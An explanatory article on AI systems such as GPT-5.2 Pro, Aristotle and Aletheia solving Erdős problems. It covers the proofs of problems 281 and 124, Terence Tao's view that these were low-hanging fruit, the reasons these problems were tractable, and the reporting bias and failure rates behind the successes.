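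The next step replaces the whole numbers with a larger space, the profinite integers. A point in this space is a list of mutually consistent remainders, one for each modulus. The share of the space that a class covers is a probability, and probabilities can't suddenly drop in the limit as densities can. So if the uncovered part has probability at least ε after any finite number of classes, it still has probability at least ε after all of them.

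The next step is to start at a point in the space and repeatedly add 1. By the ergodic theorem, for almost every starting point, the share of steps that land in the uncovered part equals that part's probability. Shifting all the classes to match one of these starting points gives a choice of classes for the ordinary whole numbers that leaves at least a share ε uncovered. This contradicts the problem's assumption that every choice leaves an uncovered set of density zero.

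Tao read the argument and wrote that "the avoidance of errors" impressed him more than the method, especially in exchanging limits or the order of "for every" and "there exists". He thought earlier language models would almost certainly have made such mistakes. He put the result in his wiki's section for AI solutions with no known precedent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that he called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far.

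### Rogers's theorem and the shorter proof of problem 281

KoishiChan then found a shorter proof of the same result that combines a 1936 theorem by Harold Davenport and Erdős with a little-known theorem by Rogers. Kucheriaviy (2026) states Rogers's theorem in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*. For any finite list of moduli, however the classes are shifted, they cover at least as large a share of the whole numbers as the multiples of the moduli do. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, the multiples cover half of all numbers, because every multiple of 4 is even. Replacing the multiples of 4 with the class of 1 modulo 4 raises the coverage to three quarters.

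The multiples are therefore always the worst case, so problem 281 only needs a proof for them. Davenport and Erdős had effectively provided one, because their theorem implies that if the multiples of an infinite list of moduli have density 1, then the multiples of the first k moduli have density as close to 1 as you like once k is large enough. By Rogers's theorem, the same k works for every other choice of classes.

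Tao moved the result to the part of his wiki for solutions with earlier literature, but noted that the new proof was "rather different" from the old one. There is reason to think GPT-5.2 didn't know the shorter route. As far as Tao could tell, Rogers's theorem had appeared in print only in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who described it as unpublished, and it was not available online. He found only three papers that cited it.

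It was harder to explain why Erdős had asked the question, since he had co-written the 1936 paper, and Halberstam and Roth had used Rogers's theorem mainly to simplify the proof of another of Erdős's results. Tao wrote to Gérald Tenenbaum, a number theorist who knew the theorem, and Tenenbaum speculated that the wording of the problem had changed. Tao thought Erdős might not have remembered Rogers's theorem when he and Graham prepared their collection. Tao hadn't known of it either, and the five experts who wrote a major 2007 paper on a related problem learned of it only when Tenenbaum told them.

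Tao's blog post about the episode led to some new mathematics. Kucheriaviy, who credits the post with drawing attention to Rogers's theorem, determines which number systems of certain kinds have a similar theorem.

Problem 281 already had a proof, so the AI's solution counts as new only if a different proof of a known theorem is enough. Feng and colleagues include it in their table of novel autonomous results, noting that the AI's proof is distinct from the earlier one. They leave out problem 397, where the AI's solution was essentially the same as the known one.

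| Problem | Date | AI role and Lean status | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 25 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof; Barreto withdrew the claim within hours | Erdős and Newman's 1977 theorem gives the answer |
| 729 | 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro adapted the argument that Aristotle had formalized for problem 728 | No earlier solution known; similar methods in Pomerance's work |
| 205 | By 14 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proof, with Aristotle for the Lean version | No earlier solution known; van Doorn had posted a similar heuristic |
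| 397 | Mid-January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro found the identity; Aristotle formalized it | Variant of a 2012 Chinese team selection test question |
| 281 | Mid-January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proof; Tao reviewed it in ordinary mathematical language | Follows from Davenport and Erdős (1936) and Rogers's theorem, by a different route |

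## What did Tao mean by "lowest hanging fruit"?

Tao used the metaphor of low-hanging fruit to compare the few problems AI had solved with the hundreds it had not. He had already used it in November 2025, before any of the GPT-5.2 proofs, for a problem that was easy because Erdős had misstated it. By January he was applying it to neglected problems in general, while also praising what the models could now do.

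### Where the phrase comes from

The exact words "lowest-hanging fruit" come from eWeek's 12 January 2026 article on problem 397. The article attributes them to Tao in quotation marks but doesn't say where he used them. It explains them as "problems solvable with standard techniques, not profound breakthroughs".

In his own writing from these months, Tao uses the milder phrase "low-hanging fruit". The first caveat in his wiki describes a core of very interesting but extremely difficult Erdős problems and, at the other extreme, a "long tail" of under-explored ones. He calls many of the under-explored problems "low hanging fruit" that suit current AI tools very well. The eWeek reporter may have turned this passage into a superlative, or Tao may have used "lowest" in a comment elsewhere.

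If the solved problems were merely low-hanging, there could be many more like them, whereas if they were the lowest, the next ones should be harder. Tao's posts fit the stronger reading better, but nobody had ranked the problems by difficulty, so "lowest" could only be a rough judgment. The wiki warns that it is hard to tell in advance which kind a problem is without an expert review of the literature. It adds that a problem probably belongs to the long tail if it appears only once in the literature and shows little sign of follow-up work.

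### Problem 124

Problem 124 is about sums of powers. It starts with several different whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. The powers of all the bases go into one list in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries on the list. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1, so that the powers are not too sparse. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.

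The answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose a list begins with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, because each new entry extends the range of possible sums without leaving a gap. In the example, the entries before 16 add up to 26 and produce every sum from 0 to 26. Adding 16 to each of these gives every number from 16 to 42, so the sums now cover 0 to 42.

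The last step is to check that the powers always meet the criterion. Let x be the next entry on the list. For each base d, let dʲ be the first power not yet listed, so dʲ is at least x. The powers of d already listed add up to (dʲ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the fractions, the total for all the bases is at least x − 1, so x is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

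Stefan Burr, Erdős, Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper. Their version leaves out the 1s, and possibly more of the small powers. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Without the 1s, Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997, but according to Tao he omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem easy.

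Nobody noticed until late November 2025, when Boris Alexeev, who works with Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the easier version. Within hours, the system had found a proof and written it in Lean without human help. Tao placed the result in "yet another category of low-hanging fruit", problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description.

Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev was far more excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him: "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute." Alexeev said that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version, and he agreed that the site should restore the missing condition and keep the problem open.

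In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn started on the Lean community's chat forum, Bloom explained why the label "open" had meant little here. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easy version. He hadn't tried it himself, "just writing it on the site and then moving on". He considered the proof about as hard as a competition problem and thought the question might even have appeared in a competition, in which case Aristotle's training data could have included a solution. He also speculated that Erdős had known the easy argument and miswritten the question in 1997. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that all four authors had overlooked it.

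Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was more impressed, at least before Bloom posted these details. He thought that solving an Erdős problem, even one that few people had considered, was "definitely a bigger deal" than answering a random question from an obscure paper. He wrote that this was a very rare event if the statement was right and no earlier solution existed, but the statement turned out to have problems.

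Two days later, after Aristotle had also solved problem 481, Bloom wrote that both problems were "definitely on the easy end". He added that he meant this only compared with the likely difficulty of most of the others, and not to diminish the accomplishment. Tao made the same comparison when he described the January results.

Problem 728 was also misstated, but GPT-5.2 Pro proved the corrected version, whereas Aristotle's proof of problem 124 depended on the mistake. The problems that Tao's wiki describes as low-hanging fruit in the long tail are usually there because mathematicians neglected them, not because Erdős misstated them.

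### More autonomy, easier problems

By mid-January there were enough examples for Tao to look for a pattern. Tao described a trade-off in which the more AI contributed to a solution, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. He divided the recent results into four kinds, from the most AI involvement to the least:

1. AI solves a problem completely on its own, with a short proof that mostly follows a standard technique. In many of these cases, people found an earlier proof of a very similar result by a similar method.
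2. AI modifies an existing solution, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one or by improving the numbers in a proof. The existing solution can come from a person or from AI.
3. People and AI tools interact in complex ways, and the AI supplies crucial calculations or proves key steps. The results are moderately complicated and novel.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks, such as writing code, finding references or drawing pictures.

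GPT-5.2's January results belong near the top of this list. The identity for problem 397 is of the first kind, and the proof for problem 729, adapted from the one for problem 728, is of the second. Gemini Deep Think's contribution to problem 367 is closer to the third.

The Decoder reports that Tao called the trade-off partly a selection effect. An autonomous system can try hundreds of obscure problems with little human effort, so people use it that way, and many obscure problems have straightforward solutions. A collaboration takes up an expert's time, and experts would rather spend it on problems they find interesting. The problems AI solves alone would therefore tend to be easier, even if AI could sometimes solve hard ones.

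The choice of problems can't explain the whole pattern, though, because some people have given AI the hard ones too. In 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, that he knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list. These attempts had produced minor observations and found some old solutions, but no further solution by AI alone. That points to a limit on what the models of the time could do.

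Tao wrote that many of the easier Erdős problems were now more likely to be solved by AI alone than by people, whether or not those people used AI.

### The caveats on Tao's wiki

After Tao praised the solution of problem 728, some people quoted parts of his post out of context. He added a note referring readers to his wiki's caveats about how much one can conclude from AI's progress on the Erdős problems.

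A problem's age measures only the time since Erdős posed it. If a problem had been open for 50 years before AI solved it, it is more likely that nobody had seriously tried to solve it than that it had "resisted all human efforts", as The Decoder puts it in its account of the wiki. For example, a headline could fairly describe problem 728 as 50 years old, although the version that GPT-5.2 Pro proved had existed for only a few months.

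A long history of failed attempts is much better evidence of difficulty than age is. Specialists have worked for decades on how large Sidon sets can be and have published partial results, so anyone who solves that problem will have done what capable people tried and failed to do. An old problem with no such record may be hard or easy.

The wiki also warns that searches for earlier solutions are often incomplete, so an apparent success may turn out to be an old theorem, as happened with problems 333 and 281. It adds that people rarely report failed attempts, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the tools fail.

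In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers argued that there is no clean division between solved and unsolved problems. A problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution, follow almost immediately from a known result, or have been tried only by people who didn't know the key theorem. Its literal wording may also pose a much easier question than the one intended. Myers concluded that the easier open problems overlap a lot in difficulty with the harder competition problems, on which AI was already doing reasonably well.

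### Easy compared with the rest of the list

In an interview with The Atlantic in February 2026, Tao called the AI solutions "cheap wins" and compared them to the 12 easiest problems out of 1,000. He was describing relative difficulty, and even one of the easiest problems on Bloom's list can be too hard for nearly everyone.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave a more absolute measure of difficulty. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he says the open problems AI had resolved, alone or with help, were at about the level of a mid-tier or low-tier problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the best high school students in the world.

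The comparison with competitions also leaves out the fact that students know each question has a short solution using methods they can be expected to know. Someone looking at an open problem doesn't know this, and may reasonably give up after an hour. GPT-5.2 had a similar weakness, which Barreto and Price worded their prompts to avoid.

How easy a problem is also depends on who tries it. Tao judged that problem 281 was "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", although translating it into that field's language would take some thought. Few people have that training, and those who had looked at the problem were mainly experts in other areas. So by Tao's standard, a problem could be low-hanging if the right specialist could solve it without a new idea, even if most mathematicians could not.

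### Searching widely instead of deeply

Tao's label also describes how AI came to solve these problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), he says current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", and he calls this work "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do".

A mathematician looking for the easy problems on Bloom's list would have to read hundreds of questions, search the literature on each, and try a few standard methods, usually without success. Even a success might be too small to help a career. An AI system can make the same attempts without getting bored, and people can run many copies of it at once. Its advantage on these problems therefore comes partly from persistence and scale, and a person of similar ability might have solved many of them with enough time and interest.

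In the interview with Patel, Tao summed this up by saying that AI tools "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth". He compared the open problems to a mountain range in the dark, with walls three, six and fifteen feet high and some cliffs a mile high. He likened AI tools to machines that can jump two meters, higher than any person. When people release them, they sometimes jump the wrong way or crash, but they also reach the tops of the lowest walls.

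This comparison is more generous than the one with fruit, because anyone can pick low-hanging fruit but no person can jump two meters. People climb walls instead, which in mathematics means proving partial results and building on them. Tao said the AI tools had been very bad at this. They either solved a problem or failed, and a failed attempt left no partial result for them or anyone else to build on.

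Patel drew the more optimistic conclusion from the same picture that a modest improvement in the models could solve many problems at once. Once AI reaches a certain level, people can use it on every problem at that level, whereas nobody can make a million copies of a human mathematician. Tao agreed that this breadth was powerful and thought mathematicians should redesign their work to use it, for example by setting very broad classes of problems instead of one or two deep ones. AI could make the easy observations throughout a new field and identify "islands of difficulty" for human experts.

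### The typical Erdős problem

Tao (2026) described the limits of the successes most clearly on 17 January, when he wrote that they were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end of the difficulty spectrum" and did not yet mean that the tools were close to solving the median Erdős problem.

The median problem is the one in the middle when all the problems are ranked by difficulty. eWeek counted about 660 open problems in mid-January, so the median would be about the 330th easiest. Tao estimated that only about one or two percent of the open problems were simple enough for current AI to solve with minimal human help, which would be between 7 and 13 problems.

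Counting problems doesn't show how much AI would have to improve to solve problems of median difficulty. One better model might solve a hundred more if difficulty rises slowly along the list, but several generations of models might add only a few if it rises steeply. According to Tao's wiki, the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. This suggests a steep rise somewhere, but nobody knew where, because the solved problems all came from the easy end.

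Tao also saw no sign yet that AI was about to solve typical Erdős problems. This is separate from his point about easy problems, because AI could have started with the easiest ones and been close to solving typical ones too. The Decoder reports that he thought even moderately difficult problems might remain out of reach. He was judging the tools of January 2026, and he revised his view as later models solved harder problems.

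### What Tao thought AI had achieved

Tao also called the solution of problem 728 a milestone that demonstrated the "genuine increase in capability" of AI tools "in recent months". In his 17 January post, where he dismissed hopes for the median problem, he called the AI contributions, taken together, "impressively large (and non-trivial)". By mid-January, his wiki listed eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress autonomously and six more on which it had found earlier research and built on it.

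The low-hanging fruit had been there for decades, and better models are a large part of the reason so many solutions arrived within a few weeks. More people were also trying, and the site had become a convenient place to find problems and check proofs. But many of the same people already had access to earlier models, which Tao considered too error-prone for a proof like the one for problem 281.

Calling the proofs "standard" can also sound more dismissive than Tao intended. He told Patel that one of the first things mathematicians do with a new problem is try methods that have worked on similar ones. Sometimes one of them works, and the result is still worth publishing if the question was important. In top journal papers, though, existing methods usually handle perhaps 80 percent of the problem, and the authors have to invent something for the rest.

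Tao thought AI was becoming very good at trying the standard methods, and that it often applied them with fewer mistakes than people do. He said that most of the Erdős problems AI had helped to solve were answered by combining an obscure technique with another published result, which he called "really great". But he had not seen AI take the next step when every known method left a gap. The models could suggest ideas at random, but he often found that following them up wasted more time than it saved.

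Tao told Patel, "The progress is simultaneously amazing and disappointing." He added that people get used to such tools quickly, as they did with Google's search engine, and that the AI of 2026 would have been stunning in 2021.

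## What made these problems tractable for AI?

Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent on every problem then listed as open and concluded that the ones it settled had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Obscurity doesn't explain why a language model could solve them. To explain that, mathematicians have cited the kind of proof the problems needed, the existing literature, faulty wording, the subjects Erdős worked in, the use of Lean and the convenience of Bloom's list. Several of these factors applied to many of the solved problems, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

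### Little attention from experts

Experts usually try the standard methods first, so a problem that many of them have failed to solve probably needs something else. A neglected problem may still be solvable by a standard method, so it suits a model that has learned those methods well but rarely produces new ones.

In his paper with Adamczewski, Bloom describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as "forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them". In an extreme case, a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing that they had solved an Erdős problem. Some of the AI solutions still have no known precedent, but Feng and colleagues find it highly plausible that people had found these too and never published them because they seemed too minor. That would be hard to test, since unpublished work rarely leaves a record.

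Neglect doesn't make a problem easy, though. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that mathematicians specialize so narrowly that practically every problem gets too little attention, and that only about ten people may understand the words in a given problem's statement. His example of a problem that mainly lacks attention is whether the Mathieu group M23, a group of symmetries, is the symmetry group of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Litt thinks it is probably hard, but that mathematicians would solve it if the US government spent a large part of its annual mathematics budget on it.

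Bloom's list also contains many neglected problems that AI failed to solve. In August 2026 he chose 68 of the 652 problems still open as the most interesting and difficult. Even if several times that many had received serious attention, hundreds of neglected problems remained unsolved after at least one run of an AI system over the whole list.

### Telling the model that a problem was open

Barreto and Price didn't establish why GPT-5.2 made little headway once they told it that a problem was unsolved, but it is possibly because of how language models work. A model produces text that is likely to follow its prompt, given what it learned in training. In mathematical writing, the words "open problem" usually come before a history of the problem, some partial results and reasons for its difficulty, and hardly ever before a complete proof, which is much more likely to follow an exercise. The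 word "open" may therefore lead the model to survey the problem, or to stop before finishing a routine calculation that would have worked.

Training that discourages models from overclaiming could add to the effect, since most claimed proofs of open problems are wrong.

The evidence comes from two users' experience with one model, and they published no side-by-side test on the same problems. Price later took a similar approach with problem 1196. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

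The label was misleading for the neglected problems because it could easily suggest that experts had tried and failed. Leaving it out gave the model more accurate information about its chance of success.

### Short proofs by standard methods

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer proof. If it has an independent 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has an 82 percent chance of completing a 20-step proof correctly, but only a 13 percent chance with 200 steps. Real proofs are less uniform, but an unreliable prover is still far more likely to complete a short one correctly.

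The other requirement is to choose a suitable method and apply it properly. Litt told Epoch AI that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at this than earlier models. He said they could take well-known techniques and "really apply them with high reliability".

GPT-5.2's January proofs fit this description, and so do most of Aletheia's. DeepMind's experts judged that none of Aletheia's five new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The best of the five, for problem 1051, uses classical ideas about infinite series, but Feng and colleagues could not identify a human argument that had directly inspired it.

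A short proof can still be hard to find, because its length reflects only the work that remains once someone has the right idea. People had worked on problem 1196 for 60 years when GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in less than a page, using a different approach from theirs. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise warn that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed.

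### Close relatives in the literature

If someone has already proved a similar theorem, a model may only need to adapt the proof. Pomerance's article contained a proof that could be adapted for problems 728, 729 and 401, and the olympiad question was even closer to problem 397.

However, people searched unusually hard for such precedents because they wanted to know whether the AI proofs were new. Mathematicians rarely discover that their own results were already in print. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happened so often with AI because the solutions were very simple. If a person had found one, it would not have attracted attention, so nobody would have looked for an earlier version.

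Nobody has counted how many of the problems that AI failed to solve have equally close relatives in the literature. If most of them do, having a close relative can't explain why AI solved some problems and not others.

For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI agents an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, access to these papers made no difference to how many conjectures the agents settled. Looking up a related proof may therefore matter less than having learned the method in training, although there may be few related proofs to find for conjectures about obscure sequences.

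Problem 281 is the clearest counterexample, since GPT-5.2's proof used a different approach from the known proof, whose key theorem seems not to have been online.

### Flawed statements

A mistake in a problem's wording can turn a hard question into an easy one, as it did for problem 124. This explains a large share of AI's correct answers. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were based on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend.

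Some of those statements were missing a condition, either on the site or in Erdős's own papers. More often, according to Feng and colleagues, a technical term was ambiguous because they hadn't given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences by multiplying their terms in pairs and adding up the products. The nth term of the result comes from pairs whose positions add up to n in one version, and from pairs whose positions multiply to n in another. A theorem about one version can be false or trivial for the other.

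GPT-5.2's accepted January proofs don't seem to have benefited from flaws of this kind. But a flaw can also keep an easy problem from being solved, as the faulty wording of problem 728 probably did.

### Number theory, combinatorics and graph theory

According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős's problems became a test bed for AI mainly because of the subjects he chose. Language models had done better in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory (the study of networks of points and lines) than in other areas.

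The questions usually need few definitions beyond school mathematics, and a model can often test small cases with a short program. For problem 397, it could multiply central binomial coefficients and look for matching products. Litt contrasts such questions with a conjecture about "the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold", an object in algebraic geometry, for which there is probably no useful code to write. He also guesses that there is much more training data on inequalities than on algebraic geometry.

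Litt said in early 2026, "just based on vibes", that models seemed to make a real attempt at combinatorics questions, while in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and went one or two steps beyond what they found. But he told Epoch AI not to read too much into such patterns, because there were only three or four capable models, and each might just have its own strengths, as a mathematician does.

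Litt counted number theory among the subjects where AI is weak, while Quanta counts it among those where AI is strong. They probably had different parts of the subject in mind. The number theory problems that GPT-5.2 solved are about divisibility, remainders and counting, whereas Litt's work draws on much more abstract theories. The problems were probably tractable more because the methods were elementary than because they were in number theory.

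Bloom similarly said in Physics World on 29 May 2026 that AI seemed to do much better at some types of mathematics than others. As far as he knew, it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a highly abstract field that connects different areas of mathematics.

The general pattern did not last. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 problems span most broad areas of mathematics and that the model fully solved 63 percent of them. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, the kind of result a computer search might produce. One paper settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on new results about elliptic curves, part of the abstract side of number theory where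 Litt had found models weak.

Geometers were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he considered as different as could be. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal Claude models.

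Elementary subjects therefore help explain what GPT-5.2 could solve in January, but AI is no longer limited to them. None of these examples is in category theory, so they don't address Bloom's narrower remark.

### Formalization in Lean

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, points out that a formal language such as Lean gives AI systems feedback while they search for a proof, as well as a final check. When Lean rejects a step, the system can try another, which is how Aristotle could repair the minor errors in GPT-5.2's argument for problem 728.

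Formalizing a proof in Lean works best when the proof needs only definitions and theorems that Mathlib already contains. Problem 728 was a good candidate because Mathlib had Kummer's theorem. The May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was much less suitable. It is 18 pages long in ordinary prose, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

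That example also shows that AI can solve a problem very awkward to formalize. GPT-5.2 first wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and Tao checked the one for problem 281 by reading it. Aletheia also checked its own answers in natural language. Feng and colleagues chose this method partly because so little of the research literature is available in Lean, which limits the tools a formal prover can use.

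A problem can be difficult even if its formal statement is simple. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had already written Lean statements for 50 of the 68 problems in Bloom's selection of difficult problems. Formalization probably affected which AI proofs people could confirm quickly more than it affected which problems AI could solve.

### A long list and cheap attempts

Suppose a model can solve 1 percent of the open problems, but nobody knows which ones. Someone who tries it on ten at random has about a one in ten chance of solving any, while someone who tries it on all 660 can expect to solve six or seven. A ready-made list makes trying them all practical, since nobody has to search old papers for questions or work out what each one means.

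Litt told Epoch AI that AI helps here mainly by making it very easy to try "the first dumb thing you would think of". A mathematician might need a few days for the same attempt, on an idle question when there are more exciting ones to work on. Quanta Magazine reports that by May 2026 a Google DeepMind team put the cost of running its best agent at a few hundred dollars per problem. Hobbyists with a ChatGPT subscription could make another attempt for almost nothing.

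Checking the answers took the most work. DeepMind's team could not have evaluated an answer to every open problem by hand, so it first used AI to discard most of the answers.

The problems on Bloom's list also vary widely in difficulty, so each improvement in AI could bring a few more within reach, and even a system with modest and uneven abilities had a reasonable chance of solving something. If all the problems had been equally hard, a model would have solved none of them until it was good enough to solve most of them.

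The list of Erdős problems had been available since 2023, and according to Epoch AI, people saw it as a possible test for AI by early 2025, well before the January 2026 proofs. The list reduced the work of looking for easy problems, but someone still needed a model that could solve them.

### Is "easy" only a verdict in hindsight?

Litt said that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the finished proof, but he also called this "a little dangerous". After a model solves a problem, people may be tempted to read the proof and decide that the problem wasn't so hard. If they call a problem easy whenever AI solves it, the claim that AI solves only easy problems can never be proved wrong.

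Some of the features are open to this objection and others are not:

| Feature | Can people see it before there is a proof? |
|---|---|
| Little expert attention | Mostly, from the number of papers on the problem, although failed attempts rarely reach print |
| Short proof by a standard method | No, though a specialist may be able to guess |
| Close relative in the literature | Sometimes, but people may not recognize it until they have a proof to compare |
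| Flawed statement | Yes, if somebody reads the wording closely and tries simple cases |
| Elementary subject | Yes |
| Simple to formalize | Yes for the statement, but only partly for the proof |
| Place on a long list | Yes |

The most visible features of these problems, their elementary statements and their place on the list of Erdős problems, do little to predict difficulty. The Sidon set question shares both features and has occupied specialists for decades. The best evidence that a proof was easy is its length and method, which are known only once the proof exists. The most useful sign in advance is how much attention a problem has received, but it is a weak one because most of the neglected problems remained unsolved.

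Bloom already had the idea that the list contained easy problems when he started the site, before the AI proofs. He was right about the obscure problems as a group, but he couldn't have said which problems would be solved first.

Bloom's 68 problems are a more direct test, because he tried to identify the hard ones "in advance". With one attempt and $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and four other models solved none. The models weren't tested on a matching group of ordinary open problems, so we can't tell how much better they would have done on those. By 29 October, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. Bloom's judgment of difficulty was a reasonable guide to what the models of August could do for $300 per problem, but it poorly predicted how long the problems would stay open.

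It is therefore fair to say that AI found easy problems that people had overlooked, as long as finding them counts as an achievement. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions they settled, but that experts have limited time. Somebody had to find the few easy problems among hundreds, and no expert had done it. Litt also thinks that automating this kind of work could be very valuable, even if the AI is weaker than a typical professional mathematician.

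But it is different from solving a problem that capable people have tried and failed to solve with the standard methods. That takes a new idea or a combination of old ones that specialists have missed, and trying more problems is no substitute. Researchers can distinguish the two achievements without hindsight by checking what mathematicians had published before the AI proof. Bloom applies this standard when he calls the solutions of problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183 a watershed. All three were famous in their fields and already the subject of many papers and partial results, so they were not neglected, however simple their proofs may come to look.

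## How many attempts failed for each success?

Terence Tao's estimate from January 2026 implies that AI failed on between 50 and 100 Erdős problems for each one it solved. The estimate was rough because people announce their successes but usually don't report their failures. Two teams at Google DeepMind have since published results from trying AI on hundreds of problems at once, including how many attempts failed.

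### Reporting bias

On 17 January, Tao (2026) wrote that a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" was one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. A person or company that tries a tool on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to report it, and a reported failure is less likely to spread on social media than a success.

Selective reporting can make a model's success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose users try a model on 600 problems and it solves nine. If they report every success but only one in 50 failures, the public hears of nine successes and about twelve failures. The model then seems to solve more than 40 percent of problems, when the true figure is 1.5 percent.

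Mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts either. Nobody knows what share of the open Erdős problems a specialist would solve after spending a day on each, so there is no human success rate to compare with the AI one.

Some users also don't realize that an attempt has failed. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, helped run First Proof, a February 2026 test of AI on ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. She told Scientific American that "90 percent of the time" a model will come up with a solution and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt looked over many of the proofs circulating that week and found most bogus. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI had written and checked and that no human had read.

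### The database of Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven

Tao based his estimate on a public database that Seven and the mathematician Ivanisvili had started to record failures as well as successes. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, covers the Erdős problems and open questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. Most of the attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Others can contribute results, but only from leading models such as Gemini Deep Think and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

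The site marks a problem as "solved" if the model claimed to have solved it, whether or not the claim is true. A separate label shows what human reviewers thought:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed the answer |
| Flagged | Nobody has reviewed it, but it needs attention |
| Incorrect | It contains a mistake |
| Technicality | It fits the wording but misses the intended problem |
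| Trivial | It follows immediately from known results |
| Known | It reproduces a known result |
| Partial | It makes some real progress |
| Plausible | It looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| Accepted | Somebody has verified it, with a citation |

Tao wrote that the true success rate was "only on the level of a percentage point or two", but did not explain how he had counted. This is best read as a rough estimate. Neither his post nor the site's description gives the number of problems attempted, and the rate depends on which labels count as success and how many answers still await review. Contributors can also choose which results to submit, which could bring back some of the reporting bias.

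A success rate of 1% to 2% on just over 600 open problems still means roughly 6 to 12 solutions. If people announced them over four weeks, there would be two or three a week, enough for a month of headlines even though AI failed on all the other problems.

The results at the time were close to this. In mid-January, Tao's wiki listed autonomous progress on eight problems, or 1.2 percent of those then open. The two figures measure slightly different things because the wiki combines the results of every AI system and the database mostly covers one.

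### Aletheia's attempt on 700 problems

A team can avoid reporting bias by running one system on a whole list of problems and publishing all the outcomes. Google DeepMind did this with Aletheia, a system based on Gemini Deep Think, which it ran from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open.

Aletheia has a built-in verifier that looks for errors in its answers, and 212 of the 700 answers passed. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant subjects, then quickly narrowed these down to 27 promising candidates. Specialists examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. Feng and colleagues report these final results:

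| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer that passed Aletheia's own check | 488 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 |
| Technically correct answer to a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct answer, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new answer | 4 |

Even after Aletheia had checked its own work, more than two thirds of the 200 answers that people could grade were wrong.

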